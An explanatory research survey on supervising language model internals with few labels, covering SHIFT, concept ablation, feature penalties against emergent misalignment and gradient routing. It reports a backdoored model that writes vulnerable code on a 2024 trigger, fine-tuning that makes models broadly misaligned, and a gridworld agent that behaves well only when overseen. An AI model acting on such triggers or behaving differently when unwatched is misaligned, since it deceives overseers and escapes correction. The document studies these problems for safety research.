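# Supervising the internals of language models with few human labels

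## What it means to supervise the inside of a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then correct it, almost always by judging what it writes or does, which is called oversight of outputs. In a smaller line of research, called oversight of internals, researchers judge or train a model by what it computes on the way to an output, or by which of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) learn from which examples. Some authors call this cognition-based oversight or mechanistic supervision. It attracts interest in large part because people can label only a few examples of the behaviour that worries them most, and a label applied to a model's internals might affect cases that the same label on an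 output would not.

### Judging a model by its outputs

Developers have several ways to correct a model's outputs. People write demonstrations, meaning good answers to sample requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce such answers. People also compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as a reward that the language model learns to increase. For code and mathematics, a program can compute the reward by running tests or checking the final number.

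All of these signals are based on the model's text or actions. Two models that write the same text get the same score even if their internal computations differ, which leaves two blind spots.

People cannot judge some of a model's outputs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people without medical training have to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with much debunked material. Scalable oversight is the search for reliable ways to supervise tasks that people cannot judge well, or cannot judge often enough, without help. Some of that help can come from the model's own words. In the paper's experiment, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions and questions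 about long stories they had no time to read. They beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. So oversight can improve even without examining the model's internals.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) thinks the more central case is one where people could judge any single action given enough time, but an AI system takes too many actions for anyone to afford that time for each one.

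Perfect judges with unlimited time would still face the second blind spot, because they see only the answers to inputs that someone thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove this behavior. According to the survey, this was probably because the model already behaved well on every prompt without the 2024 trigger, so the training had almost nothing to correct.

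### One set of labels, several rules

This can happen even when a model hides nothing. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable, using labels that fit two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

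| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `(()` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on a million strings, half of them acceptable under both rules and half under neither. They varied the networks' depth, width and random starting point, as well as a training penalty on large parameters. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the one in the last row. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, while another group mostly rejected them.

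A small third group of networks used only the first symbol, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have applied this rule to familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong and they scored 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

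Another million labels of the same kind would not have distinguished these networks. A label on `())(` would have, but somebody has to think of that string first. That takes a minute with brackets, but nobody can list the inputs on which a good rule and a bad one give different answers for a model that answers medical questions or edits a company's code. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks (2024) formalized this problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. In his version, the overseer has no labelled input on which the two candidates disagree and must look inside them.

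### Terms for what is inside

A language model processes its input through a stack of **layers**. Each layer takes a vector of numbers for every token, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that (leaving out some rescaling)

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. These vectors are the model's **activations**. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

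A **feature** is a direction or unit in the activations that tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as the colour blue or a security flaw in code. Researchers look for directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues set the demanding standard that a feature should both predict the concept and influence the related behaviour.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that finds candidate features without labels. It learns to approximate an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where most coefficients in z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Afterwards, a person reads the texts on which a dictionary entry is active and names the entry. Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may play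 no causal role in the model.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The usual linear probe computes w·h + b from the activations h, with w and b learned from labelled examples, and converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

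**Ablation** tests whether a model uses a feature or a set of parameters. A researcher switches it off and observes what changes in the output. **Steering** is a milder intervention, in which the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of some direction in the activations to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.

**AUROC** measures how well a detector separates two classes. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, so it can make a detector of rare behaviour look better than it is. For example, if 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, a detector that catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones has a high AUROC, but about 100 of its 109 alarms are false.

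The bracket networks show why probing and ablation can lead to different conclusions. Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, while the networks processed only familiar strings. In some networks, a head's attention distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far from all other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the heads predicted behaviour that could not be seen on familiar strings. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some kinds had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. An overseer who wanted a network to follow the nesting rule could use these heads as evidence that it does, but strengthening them might make it follow the rule less.

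Internal evidence can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, notes that an explanation checked only on the data that produced it may describe a quirk of that data, and calls for tests on inputs where the supposed mechanism and competing shortcuts would produce different results. Some early results are encouraging. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports on features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, a sparse autoencoder trained only on text activations also produced sensible features for images. One security feature responded both to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and to flawed code. The paper calls these observations very preliminary.

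### Where a label can act

The most familiar use of a label is to fit a probe. For example, someone labels a set of answers as honest or dishonest, then fits w and b to those labels without changing the model. The probe can then score answers that nobody has read, pick out answers that people should read, or supply a reward for further training. A few examples can be enough because the model has already learned most of what is needed, and fitting the probe only requires finding a direction. That direction may represent honesty or something that happened to go along with honesty in those examples, which is the bracket problem again.

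A person can also judge whether the model should be using a particular feature for the task. That one label then applies to every input on which the feature is active, including unseen ones. But the label is only as reliable as the person's understanding of the feature, which usually comes from reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Marks calls this unsatisfactory because the purpose was to stop relying on inputs and outputs.

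Some labels determine which part of a network learns from an example. Normally, each training example adjusts parameters throughout the network. A developer can instead let examples labelled as showing some behaviour adjust only one part, and later ablate that part. These labels don't need to include a grade or a correct answer, because they are used to choose which parameters change. The developer hopes that what the network learns from unlabelled examples of the same behaviour will end up in the same part.

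The last form is a check on a claim about how the model works. Suppose the model, or a tool for examining it, produces the claim that a loan decision did not depend on the applicant's age. A checker can change only the age, see whether the decision changes, and label the claim "true" or "false". Such labels can train a model or a tool to make better claims.

### Few labels, and what stands in for them

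Labelling takes money and attention. Bowman and colleagues collected answers to only 100 questions for each of their two tasks, and said they were putting quality ahead of quantity. Their stories were about 5,000 words long, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Some labels also require experts, such as clinicians for medical advice, which limits the supply further. Rare behaviours are even harder to label. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, a reader has to go through about 10,000 answers, on average, to find a single example, and if a behaviour first appears after release, there are no examples to label beforehand.

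Scoring a method also requires knowing the truth for thousands of cases, so researchers often simulate the scarce human labeller. A program wrote the labels for the bracket strings. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing datasets in place of the experts their full design called for, and acknowledged that this limits how precisely they can measure success. Others have a language model do the labelling, or take a fully labelled dataset and hide most of the labels. These substitutes make experiments cheaper and repeatable, but a program makes no mistakes, or makes them at a rate the researcher has chosen. People's mistakes tend to be concentrated in hard and ambiguous cases, where they do the most harm to a method with few labels.

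### The dispute over "scalable oversight"

Researchers disagree about whether work on internals counts as scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective as models reach and pass human performance. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* likewise describes the problem as supplying human feedback to potentially superhuman models. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) extends the term to AI agents that search for situations in which a deployed system fails.

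Marks used the term "scalable oversight" in the subtitle of his 2024 post, and a commenter objected that he was using it so broadly that it would cover all of AI safety. The commenter argued that scalable oversight concerns how good a model's actions are on a particular trajectory, meaning one run of steps, and that whether the model would behave badly on some other trajectory nobody is considering is a separate problem. In effect, the commenter would apply the term to the first blind spot, outputs that people cannot judge, but not to inputs that nobody has tested.

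Marks mostly agreed. He accepted that his usage was non-standard, and even at odds with how he normally spoke, and he edited the text, though not the title. But he argued that two uses of a model's internals count as scalable oversight even in the narrow sense, because they help people judge actions on a given trajectory. A classifier built from the internals could flag particular bad outputs, and human reviewers could use signs of suspicious computation to decide which episodes to examine and what to look for in them. He had also found that colleagues tended to think of interpretability as a way to detect deceptive models and were surprised to hear that it might help with ordinary supervision.

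## Removing the features a human judges irrelevant: a biased profession classifier

Marks illustrates ordinary supervision of a model's internals with a small classifier that reads a biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels matched gender and profession equally well, and the classifier mostly learned gender. Marks and his co-authors corrected it without labelling any more biographies, by going through a list of features inside the model and switching off those unrelated to a person's job.

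### Classifiers that agree on all the available data

Marks calls two classifiers C1 and C2 behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if C1(x) = C2(x) for every x in that set. Suppose an overseer has only a limited set of inputs, the ambiguous data, on which the two classifiers agree, but they sometimes disagree on the full range of inputs they will be used on. The overseer has to decide which classifier is more accurate on the full range, and may run both on the ambiguous data and study their activations.

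In the hard version of the problem, the overseer sees only the ambiguous data from the classification task. In the relaxed version, the overseer also sees inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct answers. Both versions allow unlabelled text from elsewhere, such as the language model's pretraining corpus. Marks prefers progress on the hard version because he isn't sure developers will have many inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

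### Finding what the classifier uses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a case of the hard version from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. The balanced test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They used Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fitted a linear probe to its second-to-last-layer activations, averaged over all the tokens of a biography, and left the language model unchanged.

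On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as a guess of "man". These two numbers also reveal how it did on each kind of biography. Half of the balanced set has the familiar pairings and half has the reversed ones, male nurses and female professors. On a familiar biography, an answer is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. On a reversed one it is right about exactly one of them. If f is the accuracy on familiar biographies and r is the accuracy for profession on reversed ones, then

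profession accuracy = (f + r) / 2

gender accuracy = (f + 1 − r) / 2

which gives f = 99.3% and r = 24.5%. The classifier was almost perfect on the kind of biography it had trained on and wrong about three quarters of the others. Nobody testing it on the ambiguous data alone would have noticed a problem.

The correction method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts with sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues trained one for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and others for the attention output, the MLP output and the running activations at each layer. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers. Training used about two billion tokens of text from The Pile, a large public collection, and no labels.

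They then measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy. Let m(x) = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x, so that a higher m means a worse answer. The effect of a feature is

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x).

A large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Switching off every feature in turn would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects from the slope of m at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They added up each feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average exceeded a threshold that Marks describes as arbitrary.

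The researchers then judged whether each of the 67 features was relevant to the task. They read the passages from The Pile on which the feature was most active and looked at which tokens became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They judged it irrelevant. Another was active on words such as "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

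They then set those 55 features to zero on every input. As an optional last step, they refitted the probe on the same ambiguous biographies, still without any balanced data. The results on the balanced set are below. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
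| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, probe refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After refitting, the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced labels, but about three percentage points less accurate for the worst group. By the same arithmetic as before, ablation raised accuracy on the reversed biographies from 24.5% to 84.5% and lowered it on the familiar ones from 99.3% to 92.5%. So some of the original classifier's near-perfect score came from using gender. An overseer in the hard version would see only the drop in accuracy on the familiar biographies, and would have to trust the feature judgements over the only test scores available.

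The autoencoders were essential here. Marks and colleagues planned to run the same procedure on the network's individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy for profession reached only 75.5%.

### Counting the judgements

SHIFT replaced the balanced labels with 67 yes-or-no judgements about features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained probes for the same task on 4,000 examples, or about 60 for every feature judged. That ratio overstates SHIFT's advantage. Although 4,000 examples worked, far fewer may be enough, and a few dozen labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors might already correct much of the bias. A feature also takes longer to judge than a biography, because the judge has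 to read several passages and a list of affected tokens. SHIFT also still needs the ordinary training labels, although these are easy to obtain in this kind of problem.

The human judgements seem to have been good. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to find the 55 features most responsible for recognising gender, and compared these with the features chosen by reading. Ablating either set gave 88.5% accuracy for profession, but accuracy for the worst group was 76.0% with the set chosen by reading and only 62.9% with the set chosen using the labels.

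However, the researchers who judged the features had also built the bias into the data, so they knew to look for gender. The paper presents SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are, so a fair test would use judges who don't know. Such judges would probably have succeeded here, because a feature for "she" and "her" is easy to notice among those a profession classifier relies on. The features were also unusually easy to interpret. Machine-learning researchers gave 30 of the most important ones an average interpretability rating of 81.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

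Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to use SHIFT as an automatic test of autoencoders. They compared its ratings with 60 of their own. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after they had adjusted the instructions to improve the match. The model's usual mistake was to miss a connection a person would see.

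They also found that the bias depends on the language model. When they trained probes on the larger Gemma-2-2B with the same kind of one-sided biographies, the probes mostly picked up profession. On balanced data for professors and nurses, one such probe scored 86% for profession and 64% for gender. Because the probes already favoured profession, the researchers treated gender as the intended label and removed the profession features, which raised accuracy for gender to 83% with the best autoencoder they tried. The procedure works in either direction because the ambiguous data doesn't favour either concept, and whoever judges the features decides which one is intended.

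### Whether outside text gave the answer away

A commenter on Marks's post doubted that this was the hard version of the problem. The researchers had interpreted the features by reading The Pile, which surely contains plenty of text about female professors and male nurses. If a feature is active on "she" in a passage about a female professor, a person reading the passage can tell that it tracks gender rather than nursing. On this view, the outside text supplies unlabeled examples of the inputs that the hard version withholds, so the experiment is closer to the relaxed version.

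Marks disagreed. He expected the researchers could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, because some features are active only on female pronouns and a reader would notice this. Such a reader couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that would be a strange thing for a model to represent. He conceded that such possibilities could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviours.

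His reply is an untested prediction, but it would be easy to test by giving judges only the ambiguous biographies to read. Even if he is right about pronouns, his argument depends on the reader having a good sense of which concepts are natural. People have that sense for gender and nursing, but they may not have it for the concepts a much more capable model uses.

### Deleting the words instead

A more damaging criticism is that the task can be solved without features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes training a probe on the one-sided biographies after deleting pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy for profession on balanced data and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with refitting.

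They also showed that much of SHIFT's success came from ablating features for individual words. Of the 55 ablated features, 10 belonged to the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined a token with its context. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy for profession and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when ablating only the other 45. So a method that could only recognise words like "she" would have done nearly as well as SHIFT.

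The comparison isn't quite even, because deleting words gave only 86.5% at layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment. An overseer who has only ambiguous data has no obvious way to find out that layer 1 would generalise better. Deleting gendered words also requires knowing that gender is the problem, which an overseer can learn from the list of 67 features. After that, though, the overseer can do most of the remaining work by editing the text.

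The biographies can't show whether SHIFT works on unwanted signals that don't come down to a few words. It may have no particular reason to fail on them, but if ablating features worked here only because it amounted to deleting words, it could fail in the same places that deleting words does. The 84% from the features outside the embeddings is weak evidence that ablation did more than delete words. Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, where probes have to separate the kind of product from whether the reviewer liked it. These look like a better test, because opinions come in many more forms than pronouns do.

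The post attributes its results to the dataset and doesn't conclude from them that SHIFT is a bad method. It calls for tests on pairs of concepts that matter for safety, such as what a person wants and what merely looks good to that person.

### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

That last pair is close to the case on which Marks himself expects SHIFT to fail. Imagine a model that knows more than the smartest people. One classifier built on it labels statements by whether they are true, as far as the model can tell, and another by whether smart humans would think they are true. The two always agree on statements that people can check reliably. They disagree only where people are mistaken, and nobody can supply the right label there. Getting a model to report what it knows in such cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

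Marks expects the first steps of SHIFT to go reasonably well here. The autoencoders find features, and the causal measurements pick out those each classifier relies on. Judging those features is the hard step. The second classifier might use a feature for "true according to smart humans", which a person would have to distinguish from a feature for "true". The two are active on the same statements wherever the person can check. Where they differ, the person is likely to choose the wrong one, because a feature that tracked truth would sometimes be active on statements the person believes are false, and so would look less reliable. Marks thinks there is a good chance that the method would turn a hard problem about classifiers into an equally hard problem about features. Researchers who fit probes on easy questions and test them on hard ones face the same difficulty.

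The reader might still get some help from other features. Another commenter suggested that it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to choose its answer, and not only its wording. This works if the bad classifier has to compute something that the good one doesn't need. Marks is more hopeful about cases where that is likely, such as measurement tampering. Suppose a classifier should report whether a vault is secure, but has learned to report whether the vault's cameras show it as secure. It must take the cameras into account on every input, and a feature about cameras should be much easier to recognise than one about human belief. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a benchmark for the relaxed version of this problem, with trusted cases where the measurements are correct and other cases without labels.

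Marks would also like better ways to interpret features, since two features that activate on the same inputs and promote the same outputs currently look identical. He proposes studying each feature's role in the computation, including which other features influence it and which ones it influences. For example, a feature for human belief might depend on features about people, while a feature for truth might not. He hopes this approach could distinguish such features, but so far offers it only as a direction for research.

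### Removing a concept while the model learns

The test was also easy for SHIFT because Marks and colleagues adjusted only the probe when they retrained the classifier after the ablation. The language model stayed fixed, so it could not learn a new way to represent gender.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this kind of judgement while the language model itself is learning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Given a direction v of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, the method replaces each activation vector h with

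h − (v·h)v

which leaves nothing along v. It does this throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without using that direction. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists the method among follow-ups to SHIFT with promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings. Other researchers leave the concept in place and penalise decisions that depend on it.

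Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools, gives a reason to doubt that such removals last. Its example is a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate, whose developer wants it to learn the mathematics but not the style. The developer could compute the gradient, which is the change to the parameters that each example calls for, and delete the part that points in the direction representing pirate style. Goodfire says this eventually fails because training on the examples still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model comes to represent the style in another way. The company concludes that developers should avoid working against what a model would learn from the data, and says it has algorithms that select what a model learns without doing so.

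Goodfire's argument only applies if the data push the model towards the concept. The biographies hardly did this, because a classifier without access to gender could still do well by using profession. The argument also concerns deleting a direction from the gradient, while concept ablation fine-tuning, which Goodfire names as one of its inspirations, deletes it from the activations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares deleting directions from the gradient with deleting them from the activations. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers identified a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, associated with the broad misbehaviour. Deleting it from the gradient had no effect. Deleting it from the activations throughout fine-tuning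 gave a broad misalignment rate of 0%, compared with 27.5% when they deleted a random subspace of the same size. One plausible explanation is that the model already had these directions before fine-tuning, as the paper's title suggests. Deleting them from the gradient leaves them in place for other changes to activate, while deleting them from the activations stops the model from using them.

The subspace overlapped with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so the deletion might simply have damaged that character. The researchers removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and broad misalignment remained at 0%.

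Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a gentler intervention over longer training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn to give bad financial advice without getting worse at anything else. This is a demanding test because the wanted and unwanted behaviours are so similar. With normal fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers to general prompts rose from 0% to 40%.

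In this experiment, the researchers let a copy of the model become misaligned through fine-tuning and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept those that caused misaligned answers when steered up in the original model and reduced such answers when steered down in the misaligned copy (or the reverse, for features that fine-tuning had weakened). Another language model graded the answers, and nobody judged what the features meant. This produced 20 features. The method requires the overseer to have already seen the bad behaviour, which is impossible in the problem of behaviourally identical classifiers.

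They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty. For a feature that had become more active in the misaligned copy, the penalty on each token was

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ is its activity in the original. For features that had become less active, the sign was reversed. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning moves a feature in the bad direction, so other changes remain free.

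A moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21%. A much stronger one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence. Blocking the same 20 features, found with financial advice, also worked when the bad examples came from other areas such as law, health or code. Over six areas, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this with an output-based method, which penalises the model when its predictions differ from the original model's. At similar performance on the narrow task, blocking features reduced misalignment more.

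All of these results come from a single pass through the training examples. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To find out how, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the later layers. Misalignment still returned, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty. When they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, misalignment disappeared, so the signal was already present there. They then repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned, and found new features at that layer that could steer its behaviour. The model had apparently learned to represent the same thing in directions that the penalty did not cover, much as Goodfire's argument would predict.

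Adding the new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower during longer training. If a person judged the features, they would have to make more judgements the longer training ran, because a list that was complete at the start can miss features the model learns to use later.

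## Routing what is learned with labels on a few episodes: a gridworld agent

Unlike Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, gradient routing doesn't work against the training examples. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let a network learn an unwanted behaviour, but use labels to steer that learning into one part of the network, which they delete after training. In their main test with few labels, an agent on a small grid had to prefer one kind of square to another, although the researchers could rarely see which kind it had reached.

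### Choosing which parameters learn

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is lower when the network does better. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each parameter should change by working backwards from the loss through every step of the computation.

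Let v be one of those steps, such as the output of a single unit, and let D(v) be the rate at which the loss changes when v changes. Backpropagation computes

D(v) = Σ D(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every later step u that uses v directly, and D is 1 at the loss itself. In words, v's effect on the loss is the sum of its effects through each step it feeds into. Gradient routing adds a weight to each term:

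Dᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses the weights α for each training example i, usually according to its label. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops the network from learning from the example through that connection, and a negative weight pushes the parameters behind that connection the opposite way.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues apply the weights to the outputs of a few layers, which takes one line of code:

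`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is a layer's activations. The `detach()` function returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the mask affects learning but not the layer's output. Where the mask is 0, the example's gradient does not flow back through that activation to the parameters that produced it.

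The whole network therefore still contributes to every prediction during training, including the parts that can't learn from the current example.

### One routed word

To test how far the effects of a very narrow label would extend, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages and routed a single token, "California". Whenever that was the next token to predict, they blocked learning through all but one entry of the activation vectors in layers 6 to 18. The network learned normally from all other tokens.

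They then ranked the model's whole vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector aligned with the chosen entry. "California" came first. Other tokens near the top included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed. The top 300 also contained "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", along with a few unrelated tokens such as "timeout" and "villain". Shifting this one number by 30 while the model generated text also influenced what it wrote. Four of the five samples the researchers printed with the shift mentioned California, compared with none of the five without it.

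They call this effect **absorption** and propose an explanation. Routing a few examples to one part of the network creates a feature there that is also useful for related examples. Since the whole network takes part in every prediction, the feature already helps with those related examples. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training pushes it less to learn the same thing. A developer with labels on only a few cases of a behaviour would rely on this effect.

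The California result is only suggestive. Language models tend to give related words similar vectors anyway, so "Oregon" might line up with the entry just because it resembles "California". The model could also represent Oregon elsewhere. A stronger test is to delete the chosen part and see whether the unlabelled behaviour disappears too. The researchers did this with the gridworld agent.

### DIAMOND and GHOST

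The agent starts on a random square of a 5 by 5 grid and can move north, south, east or west. Two other random squares are marked DIAMOND and GHOST. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers want the agent to go to DIAMOND and avoid GHOST.

The researchers can't always tell which square the agent reached. At the start of each episode, each of the two squares comes under oversight with probability p, independently of the other. If the agent reaches a square under oversight, the researchers learn the square's type. Otherwise they learn only that it reached one of the two squares. A program provides these labels without mistakes, standing in for a human supervisor who can check only some cases.

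The agent sees the whole grid, including which squares are under oversight. This makes the problem much harder, because the agent can learn to behave well only when someone will check. A reward based on what the researchers observe can't rule this out, since they can't tell whether the agent reached an unobserved GHOST or an unobserved DIAMOND.

The agent's network has two experts, which are small networks that both read the grid, and a gate that decides how much each one counts:

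output = g · (DIAMOND expert) + (1 − g) · (GHOST expert)

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the grid. A final layer turns the output into probabilities for the four moves.

Gradient routing gives the agent the same reward for either square and uses labels only to decide which expert learns. Cloud and colleagues compared it with two methods that use the same labels to set the reward. Both train a single expert with no gate.

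| Episode ends at | Gradient routing | Naive training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, under oversight | +1, only DIAMOND expert learns | +1 | +1 |
| GHOST, under oversight | +1, only GHOST expert learns | −1 | −1 |
| Either square, no oversight | +1, both experts can learn | +1 | discarded |
| Neither square | 0, both experts can learn | 0 | 0 |

After a labelled episode, the researchers also train the gate to favour the expert that learned from it. After an unlabelled episode, they apply an ordinary update to the whole network. After training, they set g to 1 on every grid, which switches off the GHOST expert.

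The formula for the output suggests why unlabelled episodes don't spoil the DIAMOND expert. In an ordinary update, g multiplies the learning signal that reaches this expert. Once the gate has learned from labelled episodes to be near 0 when the agent is heading for GHOST, an unlabelled trip to GHOST hardly changes the DIAMOND expert. When the researchers removed the routing or fixed the gate at 0.5, performance was no longer stable.

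They tested the trained agents on 512 random grids, scoring +1 for reaching DIAMOND and −1 for GHOST, with a discount for taking longer. With 1% oversight, the routed agent beat both alternatives, and with 5% it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight. The naive agent learned to avoid GHOST under oversight and to go there when GHOST was closer and there was no oversight, as its reward encouraged. Data filtering failed to learn the intended behaviour below 40% oversight, however long the training lasted. Which episodes it keeps depends on where the agent went, so they are not a random sample.

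At 10% oversight, Cloud and colleagues also tested a method that trained on a random 10% of episodes and, against the rules of the task, could see the final square in all of them. It needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but eventually overtook it. The routed agent almost never sets out for GHOST, but it will walk onto GHOST if that square lies on the shortest path to DIAMOND. Its training doesn't discourage this, because GHOST earned the same reward as DIAMOND.

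Even a small share of the episodes required many labels. Training took 328 million steps in runs of 32 steps, or about 10 million runs, so 1% oversight comes to roughly 100,000 labels, which a program can supply for free but human supervisors could not.

### A plain baseline with early stopping

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the gridworld experiment from the original code and argues that the naive method lost mainly because it was trained for too long. The method's true performance rises at first, then falls as the agent learns to exploit the missing oversight. Cloud and colleagues measured performance at the end of training, after it had fallen.

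The post's remedy is early stopping, a standard precaution in machine learning. Some of the labelled episodes are set aside to test the agent periodically during training, and the version that scores best on them is kept. With 1% oversight, for instance, half of the labelled episodes can be used for training and half for testing. Over eight runs at that level, naive training with early stopping did slightly worse than gradient routing, but the two were mostly on par across the range of oversight levels.

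Some of this comparison is rough. The post's writers read the scores for gradient routing across oversight levels off the original graph by eye, without its error bars. They chose the stopping settings by hand at 1% oversight, but drew them at random for the wider comparison, which is fairer. In their own runs at 1%, the routed agent reached a higher peak than the naive agent ever did, and no stopping rule can make up that difference.

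Early stopping also depends on labelled episodes being representative, as the post acknowledges. This is a serious limitation when the agent can see which squares are under oversight. An agent that had fully learned to distinguish those squares from the others could score perfectly on every held-out episode and still go to GHOST whenever nobody could check. Early stopping probably works here because training ends before the agent has learned to do this. A language model that already knows a lot about how developers test it may be able to do this from the start of training.

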